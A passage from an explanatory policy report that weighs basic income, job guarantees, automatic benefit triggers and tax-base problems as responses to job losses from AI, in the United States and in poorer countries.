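| $24,000 | $6.5 trillion | 24% | 12% | 2.4% |
| $40,000 | $10.8 trillion | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year, so today the middle version would cost more than all federal taxes bring in. After tenfold growth, even the largest payment would be easy to afford.

The table overstates the real burden today, because the government could take the money back from people who didn't need it. If the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs each paid $12,000 more in taxes, they would break even on average under the smallest version. The other 110 million adults would gain about $1.3 trillion, or 5% of national income. The government could save more by counting the payment toward pensions and other benefits that many of these adults already receive.

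This method stops working when many people lose their jobs at once, because more people need the full payment and fewer have wages to tax. More than four fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. A government that waited until AI had taken most jobs would have to replace its main source of revenue during the crisis. It would need to tax profits, land or computing power instead, and the companies paying these taxes would have good reason to resist.

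Growth might also come too late. If national income grew by 10% a year, it would take seven years to double and 24 years to rise tenfold. The United States has never come close to that rate outside wartime and recoveries from deep slumps. On the fast path in Levy Yeyati's model, most of the job losses happen within 4.4 years. By then the economy would have grown by about half, and a payment of $24,000 would cost 16% of national income. That is less than the 24% it would cost today, but still nearly as much as the federal government now collects in taxes.

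The calculation also leaves the payment fixed while everyone else gets richer. Someone on $24,000 in a country with ten times today's income could probably buy more software and entertainment than anyone can now, but might not be able to rent an apartment near her family. Growth makes it easy to keep people out of poverty, but keeping them from falling behind would mean raising the payment in line with national income. That would cost the same share of national income as it would today, however fast the economy grew.

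### Whether governments keep or create work

A public income replaces only part of what people lose with a job, so some economists want governments to create jobs instead. Gene Sperling makes this case in his November essay *On AI* (Sperling, 2026). He thinks the goal should be full employment, a job for nearly everyone who wants one. He accepts that the public should share in the gains from AI, but objects to distributing them equally to everyone, whether as a basic income, an "AI dividend" or shares.

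One of his reasons is that work gives people dignity, purpose and social connection, which the refugee experiment in Bangladesh supports. Another is that full employment gives workers bargaining power. Irwin and Brown quote him as saying that when employers compete for staff, workers are more likely to "have multiple offers, demand better wages and conditions". Unemployed people on a basic income lack this power because they have no job to threaten to leave.

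Sperling also expects equal payments to use up the money that could create jobs, and the figures support him. In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour for locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A full-time job at that rate pays $52,000 a year, so the $3.2 trillion for the smallest basic income would cover the wages of 62 million such jobs, more than a third of the American workforce. Jobs for the 15 million people in the Goldman Sachs estimate would cost about $800 billion a year in wages, or 3% of national income, plus the cost of managers, buildings and equipment.

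Sperling's precedent is the New Deal. Unemployment had reached 24.9% in 1933, and President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him it could be much cheaper to send people checks than to house, feed and supervise them in work programs. Roosevelt chose the programs to preserve people's self-respect. Sperling cites data showing that participants in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But these workers later entered an economy with demand for their labor, and the same program might do less for people who will never find another employer.

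Sperling doubts that Americans would accept payments in place of work, and notes that 70% of them fear AI will reduce job opportunities. But people with that fear might still accept the payments if the jobs disappeared anyway.

Critics reply that made-up work would waste what AI makes possible. The economics writer James Pethokoukis says, "Jobs are not the goal of an economy". If a machine can do a task almost for free, paying a person to do it gives the customer nothing extra and takes up the person's day. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the welfare-policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that countries already know how to support people who don't work. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, or are out of work for other reasons. More productive technology makes it easier to pay for them.

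A pointless job mostly wastes the worker's time. Suppose the government pays a former claims handler $52,000 a year to check decisions that AI always gets right. If it gave her the same money with no duties, it would save only the cost of supervising her, but she would get back about 2,000 hours a year. The job is worth having only if it does more for her than those hours would. A useful job might, but many people would realize that this one was pointless.

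The care and education jobs Sperling proposes wouldn't be pointless, because they would provide services that many families need and can't afford. This answers the critics as long as machines can't do that work well or people prefer a human to do it. For the same reason, his plan better suits the early years of a transition, when AI has taken over much office work but robots are still expensive. If machines could eventually do nearly all useful work, the case for cash would become stronger every year. A country could start with jobs and later cut their hours while raising a public income, which is roughly what happens to the claims handler on the soft path.

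The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), posted on Representative Greg Casar's website, likewise calls for a mass employment program funded by taxing AI. It predicts unemployment as high as in the Great Depression. With unemployment still low in late 2026, neither Casar's proposal nor Pressley's resolution was close to creating any jobs.

### Whether politics responds

All these policies need a legislature to act, which may be more likely if the losses come suddenly. Slow losses are easy to ignore because they reach a few people at a time and each case looks like bad luck. The United States passed no emergency law for the two million men who dropped out of the workforce as American manufacturing shrank.

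In March 2020, by contrast, the pandemic closed much of the economy within weeks. Congress quickly added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them to self-employed people and sent most adults $1,200. Unemployment still reached nearly 15% in April, but many households had more money than before.

The writer Matthew Yglesias contrasts the recovery from the 2020 recession with the slow recovery from the previous one, which he blames on policymakers who worried too much about inflation. Policymakers made different choices in 2020, and the share of Americans of prime working age who had a job collapsed but was back up to 80.9% by June 2023. If sudden job losses to AI produced the same response, workers might get more help on the hard path than in a slow decline that never made headlines.

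Pandemic unemployment benefits are a limited precedent for supporting people who lose work to AI. Nobody blamed the unemployed for the virus, and nearly everyone expected them to go back to work. Congress could therefore borrow the money and let the extra benefits end in September 2021. Jobs lost to AI would not come back after 18 months. Permanent support would need permanent taxes, and a rich industry would have reason to oppose them.

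The response in 2020 also showed how hard it is to build new systems in a crisis. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because the states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a percentage of each person's wage. Many people therefore received more than they had earned, while others waited months for their first payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud in the unemployment programs had cost $100 billion to $135 billion. The payments that went out quickly used existing systems, as in East Germany.

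*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues for helping workers today despite uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses. A legislature that doesn't want to spend money on job losses that may never happen could pass a law with an automatic trigger. For example, the law could extend unemployment benefits from six months to two years whenever the unemployment rate had risen by one percentage point within a year. It would cost almost nothing if AI displaced few people, and if AI displaced many, legislators wouldn't have to design a program in a hurry.

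Such a trigger would miss harm that builds slowly. It would not have activated during the weak white-collar hiring of 2026, because unemployment was falling. A second trigger could respond to pay or hiring in particular occupations. Officials would need much better data for this, and Tawil recommends that they start collecting it.

### When employers no longer need workers

Legislatures might respond less readily as the transition goes on, because workers would lose bargaining power. Restrepo, quoted by Pethokoukis, says that today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, but that in an economy with AGI "we would not be missed".

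Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and reflect what workers add to output. If half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by at least 30%, and probably by much more because the other half depend on their work. If AI reduced that share to 1%, the same strike would lower output by only about 0.5%, and employers and governments could wait for it to end.

Workers would therefore have the most influence early in a transition, when fewer of them had lost anything. A slow transition would give them more years to use that influence, but the problem would also seem too small to deal with for longer. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect governments to become less responsive as they depend less on people.

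Unlike strikes, votes keep their force. The people who voted against data centers didn't have to threaten to stop working, and the votes of pensioners and unemployed people counted equally. But it is much easier for local voters to reject a building in their town than to make a global company pay them an income. People with little work or money would also find it harder to campaign against very wealthy companies.

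Laws that people pass while they still have this influence could protect them later. A program that pays nearly everyone tends to be hard to abolish, and a fund that already owns shares doesn't need a new tax each year. Neither protection is complete, as Alaska's dividend cut shows, but both are stronger than a promise to share future gains.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies on how they would affect people's welfare, whether they would preserve people's agency and democratic power, whether governments could carry them out, and whether they would hold up under different forecasts. Power matters because a generous payment could meet every other criterion and still leave people dependent on whoever pays it. But the evaluation doesn't commit Google to fund any of these policies.

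### Countries with weak tax bases

A soft path would be hardest to achieve in countries that collect little tax. Poor countries often collect 10% to 15% of national income in taxes, compared with about a third in rich ones. Many people in poor countries also work informally, without a contract or a record of their pay, so unemployment insurance and wage insurance would not cover them.

Suppose a country has a national income of $3,000 per person and its government collects 13% of it, or $390. A basic income of a dollar a day would cost $365 per person. That is 12% of national income, the same share as a payment of $12,000 to every American adult, but it would use up nearly all the money the government has for schools, hospitals and everything else.

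The profits from AI may also end up abroad. A woman in Manila who processes claims for an American insurer loses her job when the insurer buys AI to do the work. The savings go to the insurer and its AI supplier. The United States can tax their profits, while the Philippines loses the tax on her wages and gains little or nothing.

Low pay would probably protect her only briefly. If the cost of AI for her work halves every six months, it falls from $25 an hour to $5 in about 14 months. She would then lose her job only about 14 months after an American who earned five times as much.

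Poor countries would have some advantages. A smaller share of their people work in offices, and robots would have to become very cheap to replace farm workers or street vendors who earn a few dollars a day. Cheap medical advice and tutoring from AI could help people most where doctors and teachers are scarce, even if their governments collected no more tax. A government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as some oil-rich countries already buy foreign shares, but few poor countries have money to spare.

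Otherwise they would depend on rich countries to share the gains. Pressley's job guarantee would hire people in American communities, and an American AI dividend would go to Americans. Neither would pay the woman in Manila, even if an American company had replaced her.
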